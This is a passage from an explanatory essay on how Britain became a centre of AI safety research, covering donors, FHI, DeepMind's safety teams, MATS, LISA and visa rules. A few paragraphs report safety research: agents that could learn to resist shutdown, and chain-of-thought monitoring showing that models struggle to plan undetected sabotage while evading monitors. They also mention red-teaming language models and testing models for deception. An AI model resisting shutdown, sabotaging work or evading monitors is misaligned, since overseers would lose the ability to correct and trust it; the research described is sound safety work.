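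The table leaves out research grants, which complicate Sandberg's claim about academic funders, since the EU had paid for the enhancement project. Sandberg quotes an online comment in which someone at FHI worried that private donors might hold the work done for such grants against the institute. Amlin also wanted an answer to a specific question, whether insurers' use of the same few imperfect models of catastrophes could make them fail together, as banks had in the financial crisis. Academic and commercial funders were therefore willing to pay for FHI's researchers, but mostly to work on subjects other than the ones Bostrom wanted to study. Martin was unusual in funding those.

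Academic funders became more willing to fund this work within about ten years. The European Research Council gave FHI €2 million for a project on making decisions under extreme uncertainty. By early 2017 FHI had an income of about £1 million a year, most of it from academic grants, according to Open Philanthropy (2017). Sandberg's description of academic funding is convincing for 2005 but was out of date by 2017.

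Open Philanthropy distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its 2018 award to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was worth up to three times as much as all the money in the first five rows, and was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. It covered pandemics and broader questions about humanity's future as well as AI. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) says the donors committed £6 million at the outset and set aside the rest for recruiting staff. But Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) records $12.25 million (somewhat over £9 million) as committed, with the rest conditional on successful hiring.

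FHI never spent a large part of this award. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity for hiring and the later freeze. Open Philanthropy awarded another $3.1 million for FHI's training programme in 2021, after the freeze had begun. The institute shrank in the years when it had the most money available, which suggests that a lack of money was not what had been holding it back.

### Cambridge and Elon Musk's grants

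Cambridge's first centre also began with a private donor. In 2011, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and later invested in DeepMind, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. According to Price, Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease. In 2012, the two founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had written a book on whether civilisation would survive the century. Tallinn provided seed money.

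The Cambridge centre had a different donor, Tallinn, but it depended partly on FHI, an institute that Martin had paid for. Tallinn occasionally visited FHI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, did much of the work of setting up the new centre and became its first executive director.

The second Cambridge centre had a more conventional sponsor, the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research. The trust gave £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016 with FHI as a partner. That is more than twice what FHI received in its first decade from the School, Amlin and private donors. The centre also studies the present-day ethics and social effects of AI, so only part of the money went towards preventing catastrophe. Still, ten years after Martin's gift, a mainstream British funder was willing to give a large sum to a centre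 that did such work.

Elon Musk's donation came between the two. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that Tallinn co-founded, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and FHI took part. Musk then gave the charity $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, and FHI's staff won $1.8 million in its first round of competitive grants. Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. In Britain, though, it mostly expanded existing work. Musk had publicly praised *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom wrote at FHI, before he paid for more of the institute's research, and Sandberg also dates the institute's large rise in income to the book's success.

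### Grants to groups that already existed

Open Philanthropy explained its 2017 grant to FHI by describing the institute as a "shovel-ready" opportunity and saying it knew of no other group with a comparable focus and record on strategic questions about advanced AI. FHI planned to put £1 million of the grant into reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff. The larger reserves would let it offer jobs without waiting for the results of grant applications.

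According to the same account, Open Philanthropy had doubts. It thought that much of FHI's most important work came from Bostrom, whose salary was already secure and who gave junior colleagues little guidance, so extra funding might achieve much less than earlier funding had. FHI also had limited technical knowledge of machine learning. Open Philanthropy gave anyway, and increased its support the following year.

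The choice was not completely independent of Oxford. Nick Beckstead, who investigated both grants, had worked at FHI. It had trained him, and he was one of the few people in philanthropy who could assess research of this kind. This does not mean that he judged wrongly, and he had unusually good information, but it suggests that Oxford had some influence over the donor as well as the other way round.

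Open Philanthropy helped bring Allan Dafoe to Britain from Yale, where he was a political scientist studying how states might compete over advanced AI. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, records two gifts to Yale totalling $299,320 for this work, including his salary and relocation costs for a period at FHI. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave Oxford another £323,646 for the same research. These fairly small grants helped produce one of Britain's main safety organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as Dafoe's programme and is now independent. But Open Philanthropy could have paid his salary in another city, and he moved to Oxford because FHI was there.

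### Early grants by country

Open Philanthropy's early AI grants are a useful comparison because one donor was choosing among countries. These are some of the larger ones up to 2018:

| Recipient | Country | Awarded | Amount | Safety group there already? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 2017 | $30 million | Yes |
| FHI | United Kingdom | 2018 | $12.3 million committed | Yes |
| University of California, Berkeley | United States | 2016 | $5.6 million | No |
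| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | United States | 2016–2017 | $4.3 million | Yes |
| Mila | Canada | 2017 | $2.4 million | No |
| FHI | United Kingdom | 2017 | $2 million | Yes |

America received the most and Britain came second, well ahead of Canada. Almost all of the British money went to one institute, and some of it was for work on pandemics. The table also leaves out general support for effective altruism, such as the $2.7 million that Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists for the Centre for Effective Altruism in June 2018. That charity helped bring people into AI safety. None of these larger grants went to a German or French institution. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave a Berlin think tank $444,000 for work on AI policy, less than a quarter of FHI's 2017 grant.

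The grants partly reflect where the field already was, because a donor looking for existing safety groups in 2017 would have found few outside California and Oxford. The ranking is therefore not independent evidence that donors created the British cluster. The grants could still have widened the gap between countries afterwards, by paying for more jobs where some already existed.

The grants to Berkeley and Montreal are more informative, because neither university already had a safety centre. Stuart Russell, who had spoken at FHI's 2013 conference, wanted to open one at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy (2016) gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, arguing that a dedicated academic centre would help establish the field and make it easier for other researchers to enter. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial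 Intelligence* described it as the donor's biggest grant to the field so far. So Open Philanthropy did sometimes pay for a new group, in this case near San Francisco and for a senior researcher who was already committed to the subject.

Yoshua Bengio's AI laboratory in Montreal, Mila, was more distinguished than anything at FHI and among the best in the world at deep learning, the method behind modern AI systems. Open Philanthropy gave $1.6 million to Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal and $800,000 to two professors at McGill University, over four years. It says it hoped to reach the talented students who passed through the lab on their way to other universities and companies (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It let the researchers choose their own safety projects, even though some of its technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's initial plans.

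Open Philanthropy asked Bengio how much he could use productively for safety research, and gave him the full $400,000 a year he named. The two McGill professors also received what they had said they could use, $200,000 a year between them. Mila had plenty of money for other work. *Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a $3.36 million grant from Google to a team there. But in 2017 Mila lacked a large group of people who wanted to work on safety, and sending FHI's £13.3 million to Montreal would not have supplied them, at least not quickly.

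Bengio's own interest in AI safety was recent. In a LessWrong discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one participant recalled that Bengio had been dismissive of it three years earlier and credited a Future of Life Institute conference with changing his mind. Another had heard that one of his graduate students, David Krueger, was among the main people pushing for safety work at the lab, though nobody in the discussion confirmed it. If this is roughly right, the grant helped people who had already been persuaded.

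Open Philanthropy later gave Mila another $2 million over two years for safety research, and Mila now leads about as many safety papers at the main machine learning conferences as DeepMind. It is impossible to say how many of those papers would have existed without the grants. But the grants went to professors inside a large laboratory with many other interests, whereas Open Philanthropy's money at Berkeley and Oxford paid for organisations whose main purpose included reducing risks from AI. In 2018, a newcomer who wanted a job in AI safety could apply to FHI, while the usual way into Mila was to become a doctoral student in machine learning.

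### Whether the donor could have appeared anywhere

Other countries also have wealthy people with an interest in the future. If Martin had studied at Princeton, the first institute might have opened there instead. If so, the donor explanation would amount to luck, and would be little help in understanding why Britain in particular became a centre.

Martin was less likely to choose another university than this suggests. He was an alumnus and honorary fellow of Keble College, Oxford, according to Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*, and the student newspaper Cherwell put his total gifts to the university at well over £100 million. His money led to a centre of AI safety research only where it reached Bostrom. He also supported a centre in Monterey, California, on stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which is now named after him. That centre, like FHI, dealt with a possible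 global catastrophe, but it didn't become a centre of AI safety research.

Oxford might also have found another donor to pay for FHI in 2005, but the evidence for this is weak. In 2009 Martin offered another $50 million if other donors would match it, and within a year 30 of them, including the financier George Soros, had each given at least $1 million. Newman reports that the combined money would pay for 19 new research projects on global problems. Oxford could evidently attract rich people to this kind of cause. But those donors were responding to Martin's offer, four years after his first gift, and most of them presumably had no particular interest in existential risk.

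Later, it mattered much less where the donors lived. Tallinn was Estonian, while Musk and Moskovitz had made their fortunes in America. All three funded British research because the people they wanted to support were already there. Foreign funding continued after FHI closed. Open Philanthropy's recent AI grants include $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford and about $3 million in general support for GovAI. By 2025 its AI programme had given away more than $450 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, so Britain had become one of many places that a very large donor funded.

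The objection is right that chance played a part, but a chance event can still be a cause. Martin's £2.5 million, given through his School, kept FHI going until it had a bestseller, a reputation and former staff in useful places. Much larger donors then chose it for those reasons. This is a fairly clear case of path dependence. It is harder to say what Britain would have had without Martin. Price and Tallinn might still have met and opened a centre in Cambridge, though without FHI's administrator to run it. DeepMind, which raised its money from other people, would presumably still have started in London.

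## The explanation from DeepMind's presence in London

DeepMind was trying to build the kind of AI that Oxford's philosophers worried about. FHI's researchers could argue that a very capable system might be dangerous, but they had no such system to test. At DeepMind, a machine learning researcher could work on safety next to the people building the systems, earn a technology company's salary and stay in the mainstream of the profession. DeepMind also had far more money than FHI. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine history of the company, it spent £200 million on staff in 2017. That is about fifteen times the largest grant FHI ever received.

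People who favour this explanation add that DeepMind was unusual among technology companies because its founders talked about catastrophic risk from the beginning. They think this attracted safety researchers to London, and would have attracted them to any other city where the company had based itself.

### Legg, Hassabis and the first investors

Shane Legg, a New Zealander who became DeepMind's chief scientist, began to expect human-level AI almost a decade before the company existed. Around 2001, while working as a software engineer, he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and concluded that there was a 50% chance of it by 2028. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he had expected computing power and the world's data to grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use more of both would therefore become increasingly valuable, and researchers would probably find them. He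 thought that by the 2020s it should be possible to train a system on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime.

Legg took this forecast seriously enough to go back to university. In Switzerland he wrote a doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), about an idealised agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined mathematically. The agent considers every environment that a computer could simulate, works out from its observations which one it is probably in, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. It would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, but it is a precise model of a superintelligent machine. The thesis also discusses what such machines would mean for the world and whether that question deserves more study.

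In a 2011 LessWrong interview that NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* calls revealing, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He thought the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and doubted that anyone had a good estimate. But he was sceptical of trying to prove AI safe before anyone knew how to build it. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so he expected a purely abstract analysis of its dangers to be shaky. His view was in effect an argument for studying safety inside a laboratory, while FHI was doing mostly abstract analysis at the time.

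Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009 at University College London (UCL), where Legg had a research post in the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Hassabis, a Londoner, had been a chess prodigy and a games designer. He had started a doctorate in neuroscience at UCL in 2005 because, Hodson writes, he needed to understand the brain before he could attempt AI. They founded DeepMind in November 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, and set up in an attic across the road from UCL. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can.

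DeepMind's main early investor, the billionaire Peter Thiel, had the opposite worry to Legg's. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference he funded for people who expected machines to surpass human intelligence, Thiel said his biggest fear was that such machines would take too long to arrive. Hassabis gave a talk at the next summit, in San Francisco in August 2010, after spending a year trying to get an invitation, mostly to get a minute with Thiel. DeepMind raised £2 million, of which Thiel provided £1.4 million.

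Jaan Tallinn, who later paid to start Cambridge's first centre, was much more concerned about safety, but he did not invest in the first funding round. His fund invested in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. LittleSis, a database of connections between influential people, also lists Elon Musk as an investor. Legg therefore brought concern about safety to DeepMind before the company's backers gave it much support.

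### Staying in London after the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million. Moving to Google's headquarters in California would have been natural, but Hodson reports that Hassabis always insisted on staying in London.

*Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a public event in London in 2026 where Hassabis gave his reasons for basing DeepMind in the city. The main one was that he knew Britain had talented people whom American companies were overlooking, and he expected DeepMind to face no competition there for four or five years. He also admitted to "a bit of an underdog" streak and wanted to show that a company like DeepMind could be built in London. He thought, too, that AI would affect the whole world, so the people who made it should not all come from "20 square miles of the U.S."

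Suleyman had said much the same ten years earlier. In Business Insider's *DeepMind cofounder*, he credits part of the company's success to its distance from Silicon Valley's way of working, and says the best people can work anywhere and want problems that matter. Founders of a successful company are tempted to describe its location as a wise choice, and Hassabis was speaking to a London audience twelve years after the sale. Still, Hodson's account supports the point about talent, since many early hires came from continental Europe, where Google and Facebook were not yet recruiting.

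DeepMind started in London because Hassabis came from there and met Legg at UCL, and it stayed because Hassabis wanted it to. None of these reasons involves Oxford or the safety researchers already in Britain.

The founders did bargain over safety when they sold the company. According to one of Hodson's anonymous sources, DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Under it, if DeepMind ever created AGI, an Ethics Board would control the core technology, and Google could not take it over by itself. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, and nobody published the board members' names.

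The agreement is good evidence that the founders meant what they said about risk, because they raised it when a very large sale was at stake. Its practical value is harder to judge, because it covered a technology that did not exist and did not require Google to employ any safety researchers. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, which reduced the separation that the founders had tried to protect.

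### The safety team

Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that DeepMind had "always had an AGI safety group". But in the same interview he dated the first safety hire to about 2013, so for the first two or three years the group can hardly have been more than Legg himself. That hire had already published on the subject, but he agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared that dropping his other research would hurt his career.

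In 2016 DeepMind's Laurent Orseau and FHI's Stuart Armstrong published "Safely interruptible agents", one of DeepMind's early safety papers. Sandberg includes it in his account of FHI's research. A system that learns from rewards may learn to stop people switching it off, because it gets no reward while it is off. Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that would not create this incentive. DeepMind's researchers later studied language models. In 2021 they published an analysis of how systems that use language could go wrong, and in 2022 they used one language model to write test questions to draw harmful answers from another.

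By May 2022 DeepMind had two alignment teams, and Shah and Irving (2022) advertised posts on both in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. The Alignment Team mainly studied cases in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' wishes, while the Scalable Alignment Team worked on getting AI agents to do what people want. Applicants from abroad were welcome if they would move to London.

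The teams were small but growing quickly. In an August 2024 discussion of the progress report *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, one of its writers put the number of staff at 30 to 50, depending on whom one counted. The report put growth at 39% in 2023 and another 37% so far in 2024. These figures imply that only about 16 to 26 people at DeepMind worked on AGI safety at the start of 2023. A 2023 profile of Legg in TIME mentions an internal AGI discussion group with around 600 members, about a quarter of the staff, so the whole company employed roughly 2,400 people. About 1% of them worked on AGI safety, not counting those who worked on the safety of current products.

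A small team inside a frontier lab can have influence that a larger one outside lacks. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, a recruitment post from February 2025, points out that DeepMind's team sets Google's approach to AGI safety through the Frontier Safety Framework, which describes levels of dangerous capability and the precautions Google should have ready for each. The post also argues that access to the newest models and a lot of computing power allows research that would be hard to do elsewhere.

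*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the present team as the main group at Google DeepMind working on technical approaches to existential risk. Much of its recent research concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This text often misrepresents how the model reached its answer, and many researchers had concluded that it was not worth reading. The team argued that the problem arises mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write anything down. Planning sabotage that nobody will notice would take difficult reasoning, which a model would have to write out where a monitor could read it. The team tested this and found that models did struggle to evade monitors on such tasks. The team and Google's security staff have since built monitoring into AI agents that the company uses internally.

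That last step is typical of how the work has changed. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that his team usually knew what to do but found it hard to get the changes into Gemini, Google's main model, because a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage any of about a hundred other things the model has to do well. The team therefore needed more software engineers and fewer people who wanted to write research papers. Google DeepMind was also hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time.

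The team has also become less tied to Britain. Farquhar and Shah (2026) told applicants in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team was flexible about location but that most people would do best in San Francisco or London. London had been the only choice four years earlier.

### What the lab gave the wider field

DeepMind both hired people from British safety organisations and supplied people to them. Allan Dafoe, whose governance programme at FHI became GovAI, went on to lead DeepMind's work on long-term AI strategy and governance. His move was not unusual. GovAI's recruitment page *Head of Community and Partnerships* lists DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the places where its alumni now work, along with the American, British and European governments. Oxford lost some good researchers to DeepMind, but the company also gave people a reason to train at Oxford, since a fellowship is more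 attractive when it can lead to a well-paid job nearby.

Some people left DeepMind for government. Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the 2022 job advertisement with Shah, became research director of AISI. Such moves gave the government experience it could not easily have found in a university. There is less evidence that former members of DeepMind's safety team founded many of London's independent organisations.

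DeepMind's safety team has also helped outside researchers without anyone changing jobs. Shah and Farquhar say their team advised on more than 70 pieces of external research in two years. It also released tools for examining the inner workings of Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download, and worked with AISI to study the practical problems of monitoring AI systems. Most of this help could reach a researcher in any country, though getting an adviser's attention is presumably easier for those who can meet in person in King's Cross.

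DeepMind's effect on the credibility of AI safety is harder to measure. Legg believes that DeepMind's papers made AGI safety more respectable at a time when the term AGI was on the fringe. He is not a neutral judge, but he also said he didn't know whether DeepMind had done more for safety than to speed up AI progress, and thought it had probably sped up progress.

DeepMind may also have helped bring its competitors to London. Hassabis said in 2026 that American companies had invested in the city after DeepMind and a few others showed that advanced technology companies could succeed outside Silicon Valley. This is plausible, because a new AI office needs experienced staff and DeepMind had trained many such people. But London would have had some appeal anyway. Business Insider reported in 2016 that the city had about 300,000 software developers, more than any other in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic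 also opened their London offices while British ministers were courting them, so it is hard to tell how much DeepMind contributed.

Not every new office added much to safety research. Anthropic has advertised London jobs on its Alignment Science team, including work on AI control, which means finding ways to keep a system safe even in unfamiliar situations. It described its hiring there as opportunistic, which suggests that London was not the team's main site. Apollo Research, the London organisation that tests models for deception, may have added as many relevant jobs as some of the large companies. *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals* says Apollo's engineers test models from the major labs every couple of weeks. Apollo needs access to those models, but their developers do not have to be in London.

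### Why a laboratory was not enough

DeepMind was founded too late to explain how the field began in Britain. FHI was five years old when DeepMind opened, and it hired its first technical safety researchers before DeepMind had found anyone besides Legg to do that work.

A leading laboratory does not create a safety community by itself. Paris and Montreal both had excellent AI labs, but neither developed a comparable community. Google DeepMind now also has offices in Paris, Zurich, Montreal and Toronto. These branches can't fairly be expected to do what the London headquarters did, but they show that a famous company can employ many AI researchers in a city without making it a centre of safety research.

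The founders' interest in safety probably mattered more than the size of their company. In job interviews, Legg asked applicants about AGI and its risks, partly to see how they reacted, and he says many found the idea "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, now the chief operating officer, told TIME that talking to Legg made her worry about her children's future. Shah told Wiblin that DeepMind had funded an AGI safety team for years when it did not have to, which he took as proof that the company cared.

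The leaders of other labs had less reason to do the same. According to TIME, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, dismissed Legg's forecast until 2023. Legg says both thought he was "pretty crazy". People who expect human-level AI to be many decades away don't usually set up a team to control it, even in a large laboratory. San Francisco fits the pattern, since OpenAI and Anthropic also had founders who worried about catastrophic risk. This evidence is suggestive, but there are too few cases to be conclusive.

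But the founders' interest was not enough either. In 2013 Legg had a company, a budget and a strong wish to hire, but he could recruit only one part-time researcher. Recruits were scarce because working on the subject was bad for a career, and DeepMind could change that only slowly. Effective altruism, FHI and the American safety groups first had to persuade people to work on it. DeepMind then hired some of them, which is a reason to treat it as contributing alongside the other causes rather than as an alternative explanation.

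### London without DeepMind

Without DeepMind, Britain would have lost the most during the growth period, from 2015 to 2022, when it had few other places to do technical safety research on advanced AI systems. FHI was weak in machine learning, and GovAI worked on governance. Most of the people who moved to London for DeepMind's safety teams would have had to look for work in California or do something else. Oxford and Cambridge would probably still have had their philosophers and governance researchers, and Britain might have become known for those subjects while technical work happened elsewhere.

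London's AI safety research has depended less on DeepMind since 2023. Technical researchers in the city can now also apply to AISI, Apollo, Anthropic or OpenAI. The organisations in the LISA office have kept growing, while DeepMind now recruits for safety in San Francisco as well. If Google closed its London safety team now, many of its members could find similar work without leaving the city, which they could not have done in 2018.

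## The explanation from English and ties to Berkeley

People in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area who worried about AI read the same websites, met at the same conferences and sometimes took jobs in each other's organisations. This has led to the view that the British cluster grew as an extension of the Californian one. The Bay Area had some of the most influential early writers, and later the biggest donors and most of the jobs. More people wanted to move there than could, and Britain was the easiest alternative. A researcher in London could join the Californian discussion without learning a new language, and an American could spend a year in Oxford without losing touch. DeepMind also found its main early investor through a conference in San Francisco.

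This explanation combines the English language, personal ties and immigration rules. Each needs to be tested separately, because they mattered at different times and other countries shared some of them.

### A mailing list, a blog and a conference

The personal ties are older than FHI. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all belonged to the Extropians, who argued at length on their mailing list in the 1990s about machine intelligence and the far future. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later settled in Berkeley. MIRI was already concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI when FHI opened in 2005.

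FHI started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006. Two of its main writers were Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist in Virginia and FHI research associate. They wrote about why people reason badly and how to reason better, and Yudkowsky argued that the same mistakes distort how people think about intelligent machines. In 2009 his essays moved to a new forum, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias later became Hanson's personal blog. Sandberg describes Overcoming Bias as a seed for LessWrong, which became one of the main places to discuss AI safety. Anyone who read English could follow these discussions, including people who had never met a researcher in the field.

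Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote two chapters of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Sandberg counts the book and the conference among FHI's main early achievements because they brought together researchers who had been studying separate dangers. Both also gave Yudkowsky a way to reach academic readers.

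Although these links were important, it is more accurate to say that one scattered online community produced institutes in two places than that Britain was an offshoot of Berkeley. An Oxford institute started the blog that led to LessWrong, and Oxford hosted the conference. MIRI is five years older than FHI, but Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is eleven years younger than FHI. The mailing list had members in many countries, most of which never got an institute of this kind. Sandberg moved from Sweden to Oxford because FHI had a job for him.

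### Visits and job moves

Once both places had institutes, people began to move between them. Stuart Russell lectured at FHI's Oxford conference in 2013, three years before he opened CHAI. Rohin Shah did his doctorate at Berkeley and worked at CHAI before joining DeepMind in London, whose safety team he now leads. Jan Leike went the other way, from FHI to DeepMind and then to OpenAI in San Francisco. Nick Beckstead left FHI for Open Philanthropy in San Francisco.

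Shorter visits were much more common. Sandberg says FHI was often a meeting place for researchers in new fields, and that in 2019 visitors were almost always working in its main meeting rooms. Some short visits continue. FAR.AI, a research organisation with an office in Berkeley, held its London Alignment Workshop in March 2026, with a DeepMind researcher on the programme committee. Earlier workshops were in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans and San Francisco, so holding one in London is only weak evidence of a special relationship.

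The careers of a few well-known people can show that Oxford, London and Berkeley recruited from the same group, but not which city gained more. A full count of moves in each direction would be better evidence. Without one, the best-documented link is the MATS fellowship.

### How MATS came to London

MATS fellows first spend about three months on a research project with a mentor. Those with good results can apply for an extension, and since 2023 many have done theirs in London. In the spring 2024 round, 36 of 50 applicants won places. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, about sixteen of the 36 (45%) worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), about four (11%) at an office in Berkeley, and the rest remotely. The programme had started in Berkeley, but the later advertisement *Apply to MATS 8.0* listed London as the default location for extensions of six to twelve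 months.

In 2024 Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who founded LISA, explained why MATS kept sending groups to London. Among the city's advantages, they singled out immigration rules more favourable than America's. Their explanation is better evidence than most statements about why an organisation chose a city, because two of LISA's founders, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, also co-founded and ran MATS.

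The same overlap supports the idea of London as an extension of Berkeley. People who ran a Berkeley programme helped set up the London office, partly to house their own fellows. A MATS staff member quoted in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* wrote that one extension "would not have been possible without LISA", and called the office's infrastructure crucial both for the fellows and for the only MATS team member in London. He also sat on LISA's advisory board, so he is not a neutral source, but he gives specific results. One fellow took a job with an organisation in the office, and several others started projects with people they had met there. These connections gave fellows who had come to London for a few months some reason to stay.

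The office has grown a good deal since 2023. LISA's strategy document listed five training programmes that used the building. LISA is now a registered charity, and the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* names six trustees, including Kidd and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI. According to La Vie Zine, LISA's chief executive, Krzysztof Bar, told reporters in December 2026 that it had "already outgrown its current space", which is why it has leased the much larger offices in King's Cross.

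American money paid for much of the early growth. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant to the initiative (LISA) of £1,268,000 in March 2025 and two others of £640,000 and £563,600. The three total about £2.47 million, almost exactly what James Martin's School gave FHI between 2006 and 2014, before adjusting for inflation. LISA's main funder was American and its founders came from a Berkeley programme, but many of its tenants were British organisations that needed office space.

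Kidd says MATS has supported 446 researchers. MATS runs its main twelve-week programme in both Berkeley and London, so London is no longer just where fellows go after Berkeley.

### American and British visas

Fox and colleagues did not say which immigration rules they meant. A comparison of the main routes for AI researchers suggests why London suited people on fellowships.

| Visa | Country | Job or sponsor needed? | Main difficulty |
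|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B, for specialist jobs | United States | Yes, an employer | A lottery for most companies, and a $100,000 fee on many new applications from abroad |
| O-1A, for "extraordinary ability" | United States | Yes, an employer or agent | A demanding standard of proof, hard for most people early in their careers |
| J-1, for exchange visitors | United States | Yes, an approved programme | The visa ends with the programme, and some holders must then go home for two years |
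| Skilled Worker | United Kingdom | Yes, a licensed employer | A minimum salary and high fees |
| Global Talent | United Kingdom | No | Applicants usually need an expert body's endorsement |
| High Potential Individual | United Kingdom | No | Open only to recent graduates of selected foreign universities, and not renewable |

All three American visas require a sponsor. A MATS fellow living on a stipend has no employer to apply for an H-1B, and someone who has just changed careers rarely meets the O-1A standard. The J-1 works for a fellowship in Berkeley, and MATS helps fellows get one, but the visa gives them no time afterwards to look for another job or start an organisation.

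Britain's High Potential Individual visa is much better suited to this. It lets most holders work for two years without a sponsor, and people with doctorates for three, according to *These U.S. universities qualify graduates for the U.K.’s High Potential Individual visa* (Lopez, 2024). A graduate of a listed university could finish a fellowship, do independent research and then join a new organisation, all on one visa. *High Potential Individual visa allows select graduates to stay in UK* (Nguyen, 2022) reported the visa's launch in 2022, a year before MATS began its London extensions. The timing fits this explanation, though there are no published figures on how many fellows have used the visa.

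The gap with America then widened. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for workers outside the United States, and a federal district court upheld it that December, according to the law firm Fragomen. A large AI company can afford the fee for a researcher it badly wants, but a small non-profit usually can't. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the H-1B lottery, so the American system was always easier for some employers than for others. The fee came two years too late to have influenced MATS's original decision.

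Britain has been tightening its own immigration rules. Kingsley Napley's *Guide to UK immigration and visa options for US citizens* describes a government proposal from November 2025 to raise the usual wait for permanent residence from five years to ten, with a shorter or longer wait for some people. This would matter little to someone on a six-month extension, but more to a researcher deciding whether to buy a home and bring up children in London.

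### What AI researchers said about moving

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of FHI, surveyed machine learning researchers about migration in September and October 2019. It emailed 3,030 people with papers at either of two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) completed the survey. It published the results in January 2021 as *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*. Respondents picked the countries they had a greater than 25% chance of moving to within three years. They also said whether visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to AI research where they lived.

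| Country | Non-residents who might move there | Residents who called visas a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | Nearly 70% |
| United Kingdom | 35% | 44% |
| Canada | 28% | 29% |
| Switzerland | 25% | Under 20% |
| France | 16% | Under 20% |
| China | 10% | 16% |

The results support Fox and colleagues on one point, since researchers in Britain complained about visas much less often than researchers in America did. But complaints were even rarer in Canada, Switzerland and France, which were all less popular than Britain, so easy immigration evidently did not make a country attractive by itself. The countries with the most complaints were the most popular destinations, perhaps because people notice visa problems most where many foreigners want to come.

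The survey also asked what mattered in a decision to move. Respondents most often chose professional opportunities (91%), followed by lifestyle and culture (79%), the political climate (66%) and personal relations such as friends and family (60%). Only 47% chose easy immigration or incentives in the new country, and 24% chose immigration difficulties where they lived now. The last figure was about 40% among people in the United States who had probably come from abroad, the group most likely to consider London as an alternative to California. The companion paper *Skilled and Mobile* reports the same order of reasons.

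Language was not one of the six listed reasons, so the survey gives only indirect evidence about it. Switzerland came within three points of Canada, even though its main languages are German, French and Italian. Germany was not on the list of destinations, and respondents could only write it in, so the survey is of little use for comparing it with Britain.

To check whether the low response rate had skewed the sample, GovAI looked up 446 people who had not replied. They closely resembled those who had, except that respondents were slightly more likely to work at universities and had slightly lower scores on a common measure of citations. This check could not detect differences in attitude, and people who disliked Britain or America may have ignored a survey from universities there. The answers also describe intentions, which people may not have acted on. In 2019 Britain had not yet left the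 European Union or created the two visas in the table above that require no job offer, so the survey is a better guide to why people moved during the growth period than to why they move now.

### What English can explain

A common language helped Britain, since the early discussions were in English and Americans could move to Oxford without learning another language. But much the same was true of Toronto and Vancouver, and Vancouver is also a short flight from San Francisco and in the same time zone. If a common language and closeness to California had been enough, the second centre should have been in Canada, which did not develop a comparable cluster.

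German and French researchers also publish largely in English. The Georgetown count that put Germany slightly ahead of Britain covered only articles in English, so researchers in Berkeley could read the German work it included.

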